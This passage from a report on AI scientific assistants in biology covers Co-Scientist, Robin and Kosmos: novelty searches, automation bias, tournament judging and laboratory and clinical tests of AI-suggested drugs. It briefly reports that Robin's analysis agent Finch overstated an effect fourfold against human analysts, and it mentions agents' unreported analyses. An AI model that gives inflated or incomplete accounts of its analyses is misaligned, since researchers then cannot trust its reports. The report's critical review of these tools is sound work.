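**Searches should cover mechanisms as well as names.** A search for "ripasudil" and "dry macular degeneration" would miss the 2021 experiment because the paper's title contains neither term. A better method is to split the hypothesis into its links and search for each one, using older names, related drugs and the proteins involved. The search should include patents, theses, preprints and conference abstracts.

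Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has already published an idea. If a search by name finds 30% of existing precedents, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 41%. If a search by mechanism finds 80% of them, finding nothing lowers it to 17%. A laboratory can estimate what share of precedents its search finds by running the same search on a few ideas that it knows were published under different names.

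Every model has a training cut-off, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Comparing the cut-off with the date of the hypothesis's earliest precedent narrows down how the idea could have reached the system.

| When the idea first appeared in print | How the system could have met it |
|---|---|
| Before the training cut-off | In its training data, through a search, or in the prompt |
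| After the cut-off but before the run | Through a search or in the prompt |
| After the run | Only through unpublished material, such as a draft in the prompt |

The exact model version matters because a newer version may have a later training cut-off. Preprints and conference talks count as publication here, even if the journal article came much later.

**A log should record what the system read**, including the full prompt, every attached file, each search and the pages it opened. It should also list any connected services, such as a shared drive or a messaging account. With such a log, FutureHouse could show whether Robin had opened the 2021 paper. A log doesn't include what a model learned in training, so it complements the check on dates.

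**Specialists** in a field often know about results that have not reached a journal, as Shipman's remark about ART shows. The best people to ask are those who work on the same mechanism, not just the same disease. A laboratory should ask them for their own ideas first, then show them the hypothesis and ask whether they have seen it before. This may require a confidentiality agreement.

**Word the claim to fit.** "New" can mean new to the model, new to its developers, absent from the literature or unknown to everyone. A search can support the first three at most. These descriptions would have been safer than the ones that started the disputes:

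| Case | A claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Gene transfer | Working from the team's question, introduction and references, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation that matched an unpublished result |
| Ripasudil | Robin connected published findings on ROCK inhibitors to dry macular degeneration, a pairing its developers had not found in print |
| ART | In a search that people set up, Claude flagged a repeat pattern that Anthropic had not found in any publication |

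If another group says it saw the pattern first, as Mestre's did, the last of these claims can still be true, but "Claude was the first to notice" is false unless Mestre is mistaken.

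## Why researchers over-trust AI output, and how to review it

After a hypothesis passes an audit and a novelty search, someone must still decide whether it is worth testing in an experiment. That person may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion in place of one's own judgement, or to stop looking for evidence against it. They may also make the opposite error and reject a sound suggestion because a machine made it.

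### Why weak output can look convincing

A language model can supply a plausible chain of genes and proteins for almost any correlation, even one as weak as Kosmos's for OGT. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad, quantitative and reductive (explaining something by its smaller parts). In one, people preferred reductive explanations even when the reductive detail was logically irrelevant. Most explanations in molecular biology are reductive, so a fluent account of a pathway can make thin evidence seem stronger than it is.

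Citations can have a similar effect, because readers may assume that someone has checked them. Kosmos's reports were fully cited but still contained errors. Catherine Brownstein, a geneticist at Boston Children's Hospital, has had to reread papers and their references because a chatbot summarised them wrongly. In *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?* (Jones, 2025), she says that users can easily go astray if they don't know the subject.

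People often turn to an AI assistant for subjects they don't know. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own field, where they are also less able to notice a result that is too good to be true. Ritu Raman, a tissue engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used Co-Scientist to plan an experiment on how muscle affects motor neurons. She could have devised the chosen protocol alone, but the system gave her confidence that she wasn't making a mistake or repeating earlier work in an unfamiliar area. The plan may well be sound, but the reassurance came from the same system as the plan, so a conversation with a neuron specialist would have been a more independent check.

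Heavy workloads make these problems worse. According to the same review, people rely more on AI when they are busy or the task is hard, and a Co-Scientist report can run to hundreds of pages.

It is much harder to say how often biologists accept wrong suggestions. A direct test would give them a mixture of sound and deliberately flawed AI hypotheses and count how many flawed ones they approved. The experiments above did not do this or measure how often researchers check output before using it. Messeri and Crockett list it as an open question whether expertise in a field protects against misplaced trust. In Miao and colleagues' study of steered analyses, human experts working from summaries accepted most of the analyses, which is some reason to doubt that it does.

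### The argument about illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett worry most that researchers will think they understand more than they do, even when the AI is right. People already confuse other people's knowledge with their own. In one experiment Messeri and Crockett cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge.

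The paper describes three illusions. In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, researchers believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do, for instance because a model predicts it accurately. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, they believe their field is considering every testable hypothesis when it is considering only those that suit AI tools. In the *illusion of objectivity*, they believe a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

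Researchers have more reason to trust a more accurate model, but they may still not know why its answers are right or when those answers will stop being right.

One objection is that science has always depended on trust. Few biologists could build a sequencing machine, and nobody calls their reliance on one an illusion. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reply that when a scientist relies on a human expert, someone still understands the work and can answer questions about it. With an AI system's result, there may be no one in the scientific community who does. This reply works for results that no one can explain, but most hypotheses from today's assistants are easy enough to follow. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can often still understand AI results, but think heavy reliance erodes the ability to challenge those results, and to do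 the work without the system, more readily than it erodes comprehension.

*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* raises a related objection to a different article with a similar diagnosis. It argues that one scientist's overestimate of their own understanding is not a failure of science as a whole, because science spreads understanding across many people. But this works best when colleagues make different mistakes, which is less likely if they all consult the same model.

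Others object that understanding can wait if a treatment works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni agree that patients should get such treatments, and suggest recording the findings as verified but not yet understood.

Messeri and Crockett's case is plausible but mostly an extrapolation. The experiments show that the illusions exist in people who search the internet or answer test questions. No one has yet measured how common they are among biologists who use AI scientific assistants.

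### Ideas that scored well until someone tried them

Expert approval is also a weaker test of an idea than it may seem. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, 24 written by a language model and 19 by human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10. The team compared these scores with the ones experts had given the ideas alone in an earlier study.

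| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started with higher scores than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more. They finished slightly lower, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to be less exciting afterwards.

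Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the method would work. Once results were available, reviewers noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and small or absent improvements. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. Six proposed recruiting people to judge the output, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas than on the others (94 hours on average, against 113), which might have hurt the AI ideas a little, but reviewers rated the code and the faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

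All 43 ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The gap may be quite different for a current model or in biology. Its cause probably applies in biology too, because a biologist who rates a proposed drug target also has to imagine how the experiment will turn out. A similar trial with 40 randomly assigned hypotheses would be expensive even with a cheap cell assay, but far more informative than another round of expert ratings.

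### What a tournament of ideas measures

Suppose the language model that judges Co-Scientist's tournament chooses partly on a hypothesis's merit, m, and partly on how persuasively the text presents it, p. The chance that A beats B then depends on

(m_A + p_A) − (m_B + p_B)

Playing more matches gives a more precise estimate of m + p, but it can't separate merit (m) from persuasiveness (p). If the two vary equally and independently among 100 hypotheses, the winner will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on both. The hypothesis with the most merit would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in merit.

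Rewriting hypotheses can add to the problem. If the Evolution agent improves only a hypothesis's wording, and this adds 100 points to its rating, the new version will win 64% of its matches against equally good rivals. Debates over competing hypotheses should expose some bad arguments, but the same model writes both sides and judges the result, so it can miss the same flaw in all three roles.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared language models' ratings of hypotheses with scientists' ratings. The team had 26 language models propose hypotheses for the puzzles in recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate them. Usable ratings came from 5,259 scientists, most of them in biology or medicine. When language models rated the same hypotheses, their scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores. The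 models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores.

Comparing two hypotheses directly, as a tournament does, helped only a little. The models' choices of the more novel hypothesis matched the scientists' 53 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. The models also favoured machine-written ideas. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's novelty scores averaged 6.67 for the models' hypotheses and 4.36 for the authors' own.

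Nobody knew which hypotheses were correct, so the scientists' ratings can't be treated as the truth either. Co-Scientist's judging is also more elaborate than asking a model a single question. Training can improve AI judges. A fairly small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences beat the leading judge models by up to 27%, but it also learned the scientists' preference for safe ideas.

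According to Jones, experts rated Co-Scientist's ideas slightly higher for novelty and impact than those of Gemini 2.0 or OpenAI's o1 working alone. But this small comparison by Gottweis and colleagues was between systems, so it provides little evidence of whether Co-Scientist's tournament ranks the hypotheses from a single run correctly. A laboratory could test this by taking 20 hypotheses from one run, rewriting them all in the same plain format, and asking specialists to rank them without seeing the tournament's ratings.

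### Rejecting sound suggestions

Too little trust in AI output can also be a problem. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists whose papers had more citations were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them just as novel, feasible and likely to be true as other scientists did. The scientists rated no hypotheses from other people, so we can't tell whether the more-cited scientists were prejudiced against AI or simply preferred their own ideas to anyone else's.

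Gary Peltz, a medical researcher at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for drugs to treat liver fibrosis. It suggested three, and Peltz added two that had much more literature behind them. In tests on miniature livers grown from human cells, two of the AI's three drugs looked promising and neither of Peltz's did, so a laboratory that tested only his choices would have found no promising drug. But five drugs are far too few to show that the system chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five were promising and it made no difference who chose them, both would be among the AI's three about 30% of the time by chance.

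Brownstein's experience is another reason not to adopt a blanket policy. Despite the earlier wasted hours, she asked an AI system called Virtual Lab to criticise a draft paper. It suggested asking patients where the research should go next, which none of the colleagues who had read the draft had mentioned.

### Whether AI narrows the questions a field asks

A field can suffer when its laboratories all receive similar AI suggestions, even if each suggestion is reasonable. Messeri and Crockett compare this to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

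Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, about 311,000 of which used AI. They placed the papers on a map of topics and measured how far random samples spread from their centre. The samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less than those of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that they shared a popular topic without building on each other's work. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, so they have little personal reason to stop.

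These figures describe AI papers, which were under 1% of the total, and do not show that science as a whole has shrunk. Most of the AI papers used older methods such as image classifiers, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among those that did not.

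Evidence about AI agents is more mixed. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five methods, including a tournament modelled on Co-Scientist. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas, even though the prompts asked for novelty. Each run started from five papers, and the ideas stayed closer to those papers than human follow-up papers did. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one of the five, perhaps in passing. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as those of human authors. Older chat models produced much more uniform ones.

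Bao and colleagues did find one persistent gap. Scientists predicted the absence of an expected effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so even less often. In 91% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

AI can also widen the range of topics a field studies. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's predicted structures became available in 2021, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They saw no sign yet of the same shift in early drug development. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI work concentrates where data are plentiful, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none.

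*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation that helps explain when uniform advice does harm. The simulation represents a research strategy as a list of N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain animal model. How much each decision contributes to the strategy's success also depends on K other decisions. If K is zero, a team can improve each decision separately. If K is large, a change that helps one team may hurt another, and teams easily get stuck on a strategy that no single change would improve.

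The simulated teams could experiment, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI system that advised on some of their decisions. Giving every team the same advice helped only if those decisions were largely independent of the rest and teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice that accounted for each team's other decisions helped in many more conditions. The simulation doesn't measure how many real problems involve largely independent decisions, but its results give laboratories a reason to tell an AI assistant about their own methods and constraints instead of asking a generic question.

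### A procedure for human review

The steps below would suit hypotheses that researchers are about to test with scarce money or samples. The evidence for these steps is uneven and mostly indirect.

**The reviewer judges the hypothesis before reading the AI's argument.** The reviewer gets the hypothesis in one plain sentence, along with the main data, and writes down how likely it is to be true and why. The reviewer then reads the AI's argument and gives a second estimate. If the estimate jumps from 10% to 60%, the reviewer should be able to name the fact that caused the change. If there isn't one, the change probably came from how the argument was written.

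The experiments on appealing explanations support this step, though they did not test it. The step also carries a risk. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer hypotheses that resemble their own work, and making a first judgement could strengthen that preference. Mixing in hypotheses from colleagues and hiding the source of all of them, as Si and colleagues did, makes it harder to favour or penalise hypotheses because they came from AI.

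**Checking the raw data and code** is the best-supported review step. Redoing an analysis exposed Kosmos's false correlation for carnosine. Access to logs and code also made Luo and colleagues' reviewer much more accurate, although that reviewer was a language model.

**Planting known errors** helps estimate how many real ones a reviewer missed. A colleague inserts a few mistakes, such as swapped sample labels or a citation that does not support its claim, and keeps a list so they can be removed after the review. Reviewers should be told that this happens. Suppose a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors and also finds 12 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably around 20 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 8. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, since the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, which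 would mean between 14 and 39 real errors.

The colleague should also include a few odd-looking suggestions that unpublished experiments have already confirmed, to measure how often the reviewer rejects good ideas. The case for planting errors is based more on this arithmetic than on trials. One of the questions Messeri and Crockett list for future research is which interventions protect scientists from illusions of understanding.

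**Reviewers should say in advance what result would change their verdict.** One reviewer in the earlier study that Si and colleagues drew on wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Almost any idea would pass on those terms. For KIRA6, a reviewer might have written, "I will drop this unless at least three of the four leukaemia lines respond at lower doses than the non-cancerous cells." Only two did. Another reviewer might reasonably have accepted a drug that works in fewer lines, but would have had to say so before seeing the data. Reviewers should also describe what a finding of no effect would look like, because the assistant is unlikely to suggest it.

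## Testing hypotheses in the laboratory and the clinic

After a reviewer has approved a hypothesis and specified what result would refute it, researchers have to test it. A positive result makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but how much more likely depends partly on how many bad hypotheses went through the same test.

### What a positive result is worth

The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from three numbers:

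- π, the share of tested hypotheses that are true
- the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis
- α, the false positive rate, which is its chance of passing a false one

Out of N hypotheses, πN are true, and the test passes power × πN of these. The other (1 − π)N are false, and the test passes α × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives

PPV = (power × π) / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

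Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them true, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. On average it gets 40 true positives and 47.5 false ones, so a positive result is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these assumptions.

| Setting | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of hypotheses true | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
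| 20% true | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 5% true, but only 20% power | 10 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 5% true, counting only positives that pass an independent repeat | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

The repeat helps so much because each positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power/α, which is 16 here. The odds start at 1:19, rise to 16:19 after one positive result, and reach 256:19 after two. But the repeat also rejects 8 of the 40 true hypotheses.

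Repeating an assay only works if the repeat is independent. Suppose half of the false positives came from a flaw in the assay, for example because the drugs glow at the wavelength the detector measures. Those drugs would pass every time, and repeating the same assay would raise the PPV from 46% to only 56%.

### Cheap ideas and slow experiments

Robin's developers estimate that it cuts the mental work in one cycle of discovery from about 900 hours to less than two, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates*. But the cells in Robin's eye experiments still had to fill the dish and then mature for another seven days before anyone could add a drug.

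Laboratory testing capacity now limits how many true hypotheses can be found. If a laboratory can run 100 tests a year and 5% of its hypotheses are true, it will find about four true ones, whether its list has 100 entries or 10,000. If a system could rank the list so that 20% of the top 100 were true, the laboratory would find 16, and its positive results would be more reliable.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the same bottleneck and urges governments to fund more laboratory capacity, including automated laboratories. The company has an interest in this because its product is more useful when others can test the output. Automated laboratories can't make cells grow faster, and the paper acknowledges that they are also expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields.

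A laboratory would most like to know what share of an AI system's top suggestions are true, but nobody has a good estimate for biology. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal", and the experiments behind the two *Nature* papers of May 2026 show why.

### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's suggested leukaemia drugs to test in each of two rounds. The first round allowed drugs that already had some laboratory evidence against the disease, such as binimetinib and pacritinib. *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that the experts picked five drugs and three were active against leukaemia cells.

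Three out of five is hard to interpret without knowing how often other drugs would have worked, since many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish. Three or more hits out of five would occur by chance about 6% of the time if 20% of comparable drugs were active in this assay, and 32% of the time if 40% were. A rate of 40% seems plausible for drugs that other people had already seen working against leukaemia. The team could have estimated the rate by running 20 randomly chosen cancer drugs through the same assay, but it does not appear to have done this, or to have tested drugs that experts chose without the system.

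The second round was harder because it excluded drugs with earlier evidence. One of the three drugs, KIRA6, worked. It is often quoted as acting on leukaemia cells at concentrations "up to 18 times lower" than on healthy control cells. The comparison is valuable because a drug that poisons all cells is no use as a treatment, but the figure of 18 comes from a single leukaemia line. Gottweis and colleagues found that KIRA6 acted on two of the other three lines only at higher concentrations than on the non-cancerous cells. A patient's leukaemia may resemble any of the four lines or none of them.

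### A better comparison in liver fibrosis

Co-Scientist's work on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue, had better controls. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers asked it which epigenomic changes (chemical changes that affect how cells read their DNA) might drive the disease. It proposed blocking three proteins. Gary Peltz picked two other targets from the literature, which were the unsuccessful choices mentioned in the discussion of rejected suggestions.

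The team grew miniature livers from human stem cells. The cells that made collagen glowed, and they glowed more when the team added TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring. An effective drug would limit the glow without killing cells, so the team counted nuclei to check for cell death. Untreated livers served as the healthy control, and livers given only TGFβ served as the diseased control. Three types of drug already known to reduce scarring in this system did so again, which confirmed that the assay could detect an effective drug.

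Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets, HDAC and BRD4, prevented scarring. The team tried three drugs against BRD4 and all worked, so the effect probably comes from blocking BRD4 rather than from some other property of a single drug. The drug against the third target, DNMT1, failed and was toxic.

Besides the small number of targets, there are two reasons for caution. One scientist's picks are a weak measure of human judgement, particularly when that scientist also co-wrote the study. The team also added each drug at the same moment as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, whereas patients usually have scars by the time they seek treatment. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs against liver fibrosis have looked promising before trials and then failed in them.

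### Robin's eye experiments

Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin propose 30 existing drugs that might make retinal cells engulf more debris. A language model ranked the drugs in a tournament, following instructions that another model had written based on experts' comparisons. The team then tested the top-ranked drugs in the laboratory.

The team treated ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human retinal cells, with a drug for an hour, then added particles that light up only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later, a machine measured the brightness of each cell. Control cells received only DMSO, the solvent that carries the drugs. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which retinal cells clear away in the eye, but the team used particles made from *E. coli* bacteria because these were available. A drug that helps cells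 swallow bacteria might not help as much with the natural debris.

In the first round, Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased engulfing. In the second, ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, appeared to do better. Robin's analysis agent, Finch, calculated a 7.5-fold increase over the solvent, but a human scientist working from the same measurements got 1.75-fold. The *Nature* version reports 1.89-fold. The human analysis also subtracted background light, but the background was minimal, so this doesn't explain a fourfold disagreement. All three figures show an increase, but a laboratory that had decided in advance to pursue only drugs that at least doubled engulfing would have kept ripasudil based on Finch's figure and dropped it based on either of the others.

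The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 is even weaker. Ghareeb and colleagues tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug. They accept that a definitive comparison would need several doses.

The gene follow-up also tested Y-27632, not ripasudil. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells, and that experiment found a threefold rise in ABCA1, the gene for a fat-pumping protein. The statistical evidence for the rise is overwhelming, but the experiment does not establish that ripasudil has the same effect, or that the extra ABCA1 helps the cells clear debris rather than merely accompanying the clearance.

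It is unclear how many drugs the team tested. The preprint describes five candidates in the first round and ten in the second, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten for the first round. The preprint's methods list 21 compounds, which is consistent with ten candidates in each round, since one first-round candidate was a pair of compounds. If so, the preprint's main text leaves out five first-round candidates. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a pilot experiment, but readers need the correct total to calculate Robin's success rate.

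The preprint describes no tests of randomly chosen drugs or of drugs that specialists had picked on their own. For the *Nature* version, Ghareeb and colleagues added a test in primary human retinal cells, which come from tissue rather than a long-established cell line. This is an improvement because it makes the result less likely to be an artefact of one cell line. They also highlight a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

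| Experiment | Who chose the candidates | Result | Main controls | Random or human-chosen comparators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, earlier evidence allowed | Experts, from Co-Scientist's suggestions | 3 of 5 drugs active | Not clear from published summaries | None reported |
| Leukaemia, no earlier evidence | Experts, from an AI list | 1 of 3 drugs active | One non-cancerous cell line | None reported |
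| Liver fibrosis | Co-Scientist | 2 of 3 targets worked | Untreated tissue, TGFβ alone, known drugs | Two targets from one scientist; neither worked |
| Retinal cells | The team, from Robin's ranking | Two ROCK inhibitors, later KL001 | Solvent only | None described |

These experiments show that both systems can propose drugs that have an effect in human cells, as C2S-Scale did with its one confirmed prediction. They don't show how much better the systems are than a competent pharmacologist, or than picking drugs from a catalogue.

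### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Some AI-assisted hypotheses have advanced well beyond tests in cell cultures. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI and Imperial College London proposed in *The Lancet* that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might treat the new coronavirus. They had searched the company's knowledge graph for ways to stop the virus from entering lung cells, and chose to target AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material. The graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked AAK1 strongly. The researchers preferred baricitinib because it seemed able to block AAK1 at tolerable doses and also calms the immune system.

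Three large randomised trials followed in hospitalised patients.

| Trial | Patients | Result with baricitinib |
|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Median recovery in 7 days instead of 8; deaths 5.1% against 7.8%, a difference that could be chance |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | No clear effect on its main measure, progression of the disease; deaths 8% against 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Deaths 12% against 14% |

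RECOVERY is the most important of the three trials because it was by far the largest and its main outcome, from the start, was death within 28 days. Baricitinib cut the death rate by about 13%, much less than COV-BARRIER had suggested. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the patients, most of whom in RECOVERY were already taking steroids. But a striking result from a smaller trial is also expected to shrink in a larger one when it was not the smaller trial's main outcome. Pooling RECOVERY's data with those of eight earlier trials, covering about 12,000 patients in all, gave a reduction of about 20%. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for hospitalised adults with COVID-19 in 2022.

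Baricitinib's success against COVID-19 is the best clinical result so far from an AI-assisted hypothesis in biology, and it saved lives. However, the drug may have worked partly for a different reason than the one that prompted the search. The search began with blocking the virus's entry, and the trials did not test whether baricitinib does that in patients. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, which calm the immune system without blocking AAK1, also reduce deaths from severe COVID-19, so calming the immune system is the more likely explanation for most of baricitinib's benefit. Doctors can prescribe the drug without knowing which mechanism is responsible, but the uncertainty matters to a company that wants to use the same graph to find more antiviral drugs.

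### An eczema drug that failed

BenevolentAI also used its platform to find a target for a new drug of its own. BEN-2293 was an eczema ointment that blocked three related receptors, called Trk receptors. The company expected this to reduce both itching and inflammation. It tested the ointment on 91 people with mild to moderate eczema in a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. In April 2023 the company announced that the ointment was safe but had not reduced itching or inflammation more than a placebo.

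One failure is weak evidence about the method, because about 70% of drugs that enter phase 2 go no further, regardless of who or what proposed them. But BEN-2293 also had more ways to fail than baricitinib. Baricitinib was an approved medicine with known doses and side effects, so only its new use was in doubt. For BEN-2293 to work, the target, the molecule and its delivery method all had to be right.

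### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

Rentosertib is further along than any other drug for which AI both picked the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) describes how an AI analysis drawing on gene activity data identified TNIK, a protein that several scarring signals act through, as a target. Generative software then designed a molecule to block it. Getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. The candidate reduced scarring in animals, and it was safe enough in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people for testing to continue.

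The phase 2a trial in China then randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients could keep taking their usual medicines. Side effects included liver toxicity and diarrhoea, and the review describes the drug as tolerable.

The result for forced vital capacity attracted attention. This is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, and it normally falls as the disease progresses. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, another review, reports that patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3. It adds that the drug's efficacy still needs confirmation.

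Each group had only about 18 patients, and the published 95% intervals run from 11 to 186 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and from −116 to 76 for the placebo group. The difference between the groups is 119 millilitres, but those intervals are compatible with anything from no difference to about 240. The figure also comes from one of three dose groups, so there were three opportunities for a good result to arise by chance. Promising early results in lung fibrosis have also failed to hold up before. Pamrevlumab, a drug developed without AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 2 trial of 103 patients and then failed in a phase 3 trial of 356.

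*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* lists rentosertib as a success and treats its progress to trials in patients as validation of the approach. That is too generous, because reaching phase 2a shows only that a molecule is reasonably safe and that someone will fund a trial. BEN-2293 also reached phase 2a, but failed to show efficacy there.

The better test, a phase 3 trial of rentosertib, has begun. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the trial in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in September that the first patient had received a dose. There is also a phase 2a trial planned for 60 patients in the United States, which matters because all the efficacy data so far come from one country. In 2025, the team behind the earlier phase 2a trial wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug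 from AI-powered discovery had yet come successfully through clinical testing. A good phase 3 result would change that, although failure would be unsurprising.

### Deciding what to test, and how

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test should start with those that offer the best value for money. A rough way to rank them is to multiply the chance that the hypothesis is true by the test's power and the value of knowing, then divide by the cost. This often favours running a cheap assay on many candidates and an expensive one on those that pass. The estimates will be crude, but writing them down at least keeps the laboratory from testing the most persuasively worded hypothesis first by default.

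The laboratory should then write down the prediction, the planned analysis and the result that would count as failure before collecting any data. "Ripasudil increases engulfing" is too vague. A usable version might be "ripasudil at 20 micromolar increases median brightness by at least 50% over solvent in each of three separate experiments, analyzed with this script, or we drop the hypothesis". Specifying the script matters as much as specifying the threshold, because Finch and the human analyst got very different results from the same data.

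The experiment should include four kinds of comparator. Solvent alone shows what happens with no drug. A drug known to work shows that the assay can detect one, as in the liver study. Randomly chosen drugs show how easy the assay is to pass, and drugs that a specialist chose without AI show whether the system adds anything to what the laboratory could already do. Samples should carry coded labels so that neither the person nor the agent analysing the data knows which is which.

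Comparing AI-chosen drugs with randomly chosen ones takes more candidates than people tend to expect. If three of five AI-chosen drugs work and none of five random ones do, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 17% of the time. With 20 drugs in each group, 9 hits against 2 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Forty drugs is a lot to test in miniature livers but manageable for an assay in 96-well plates, like the one used to test ripasudil.

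Any hit then needs to be repeated in a test with different sources of error from the first. For ripasudil, this would mean using natural debris instead of bacterial particles, cells from several donors, and a dose that could realistically reach the back of the eye. A second laboratory should do at least one of the repeats with its own batch of the drug, because a contaminated batch or a miscalibrated machine will keep producing the same false result if it is reused.

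Finally, the laboratory should report every candidate it tested, with doses and results, including the ones that did nothing. Leaving out the failures misleads readers, as an agent's unreported analyses do, because a single hit among 15 drugs could easily be luck. The failures are also useful to the next AI system, which might otherwise suggest them again.

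## Recording the work so that others can repeat it

Other researchers can check a finding in three ways. They can rerun the same code on the same data to see whether they get the same numbers. They can analyse the same data by another reasonable method to see whether the conclusion holds. Or they can look for the effect in new samples. Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026), in *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, call these reproducibility, robustness and replicability, though some fields use the words differently.

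Rerunning a study's code can easily reproduce a false finding. Anyone who reran the code of the retracted cancer microbiome study would have got the same wrong numbers. But critics found its errors largely because they had the data and the code. When a team doesn't share these, finding even a simple mistake can take a lot of investigation.

### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

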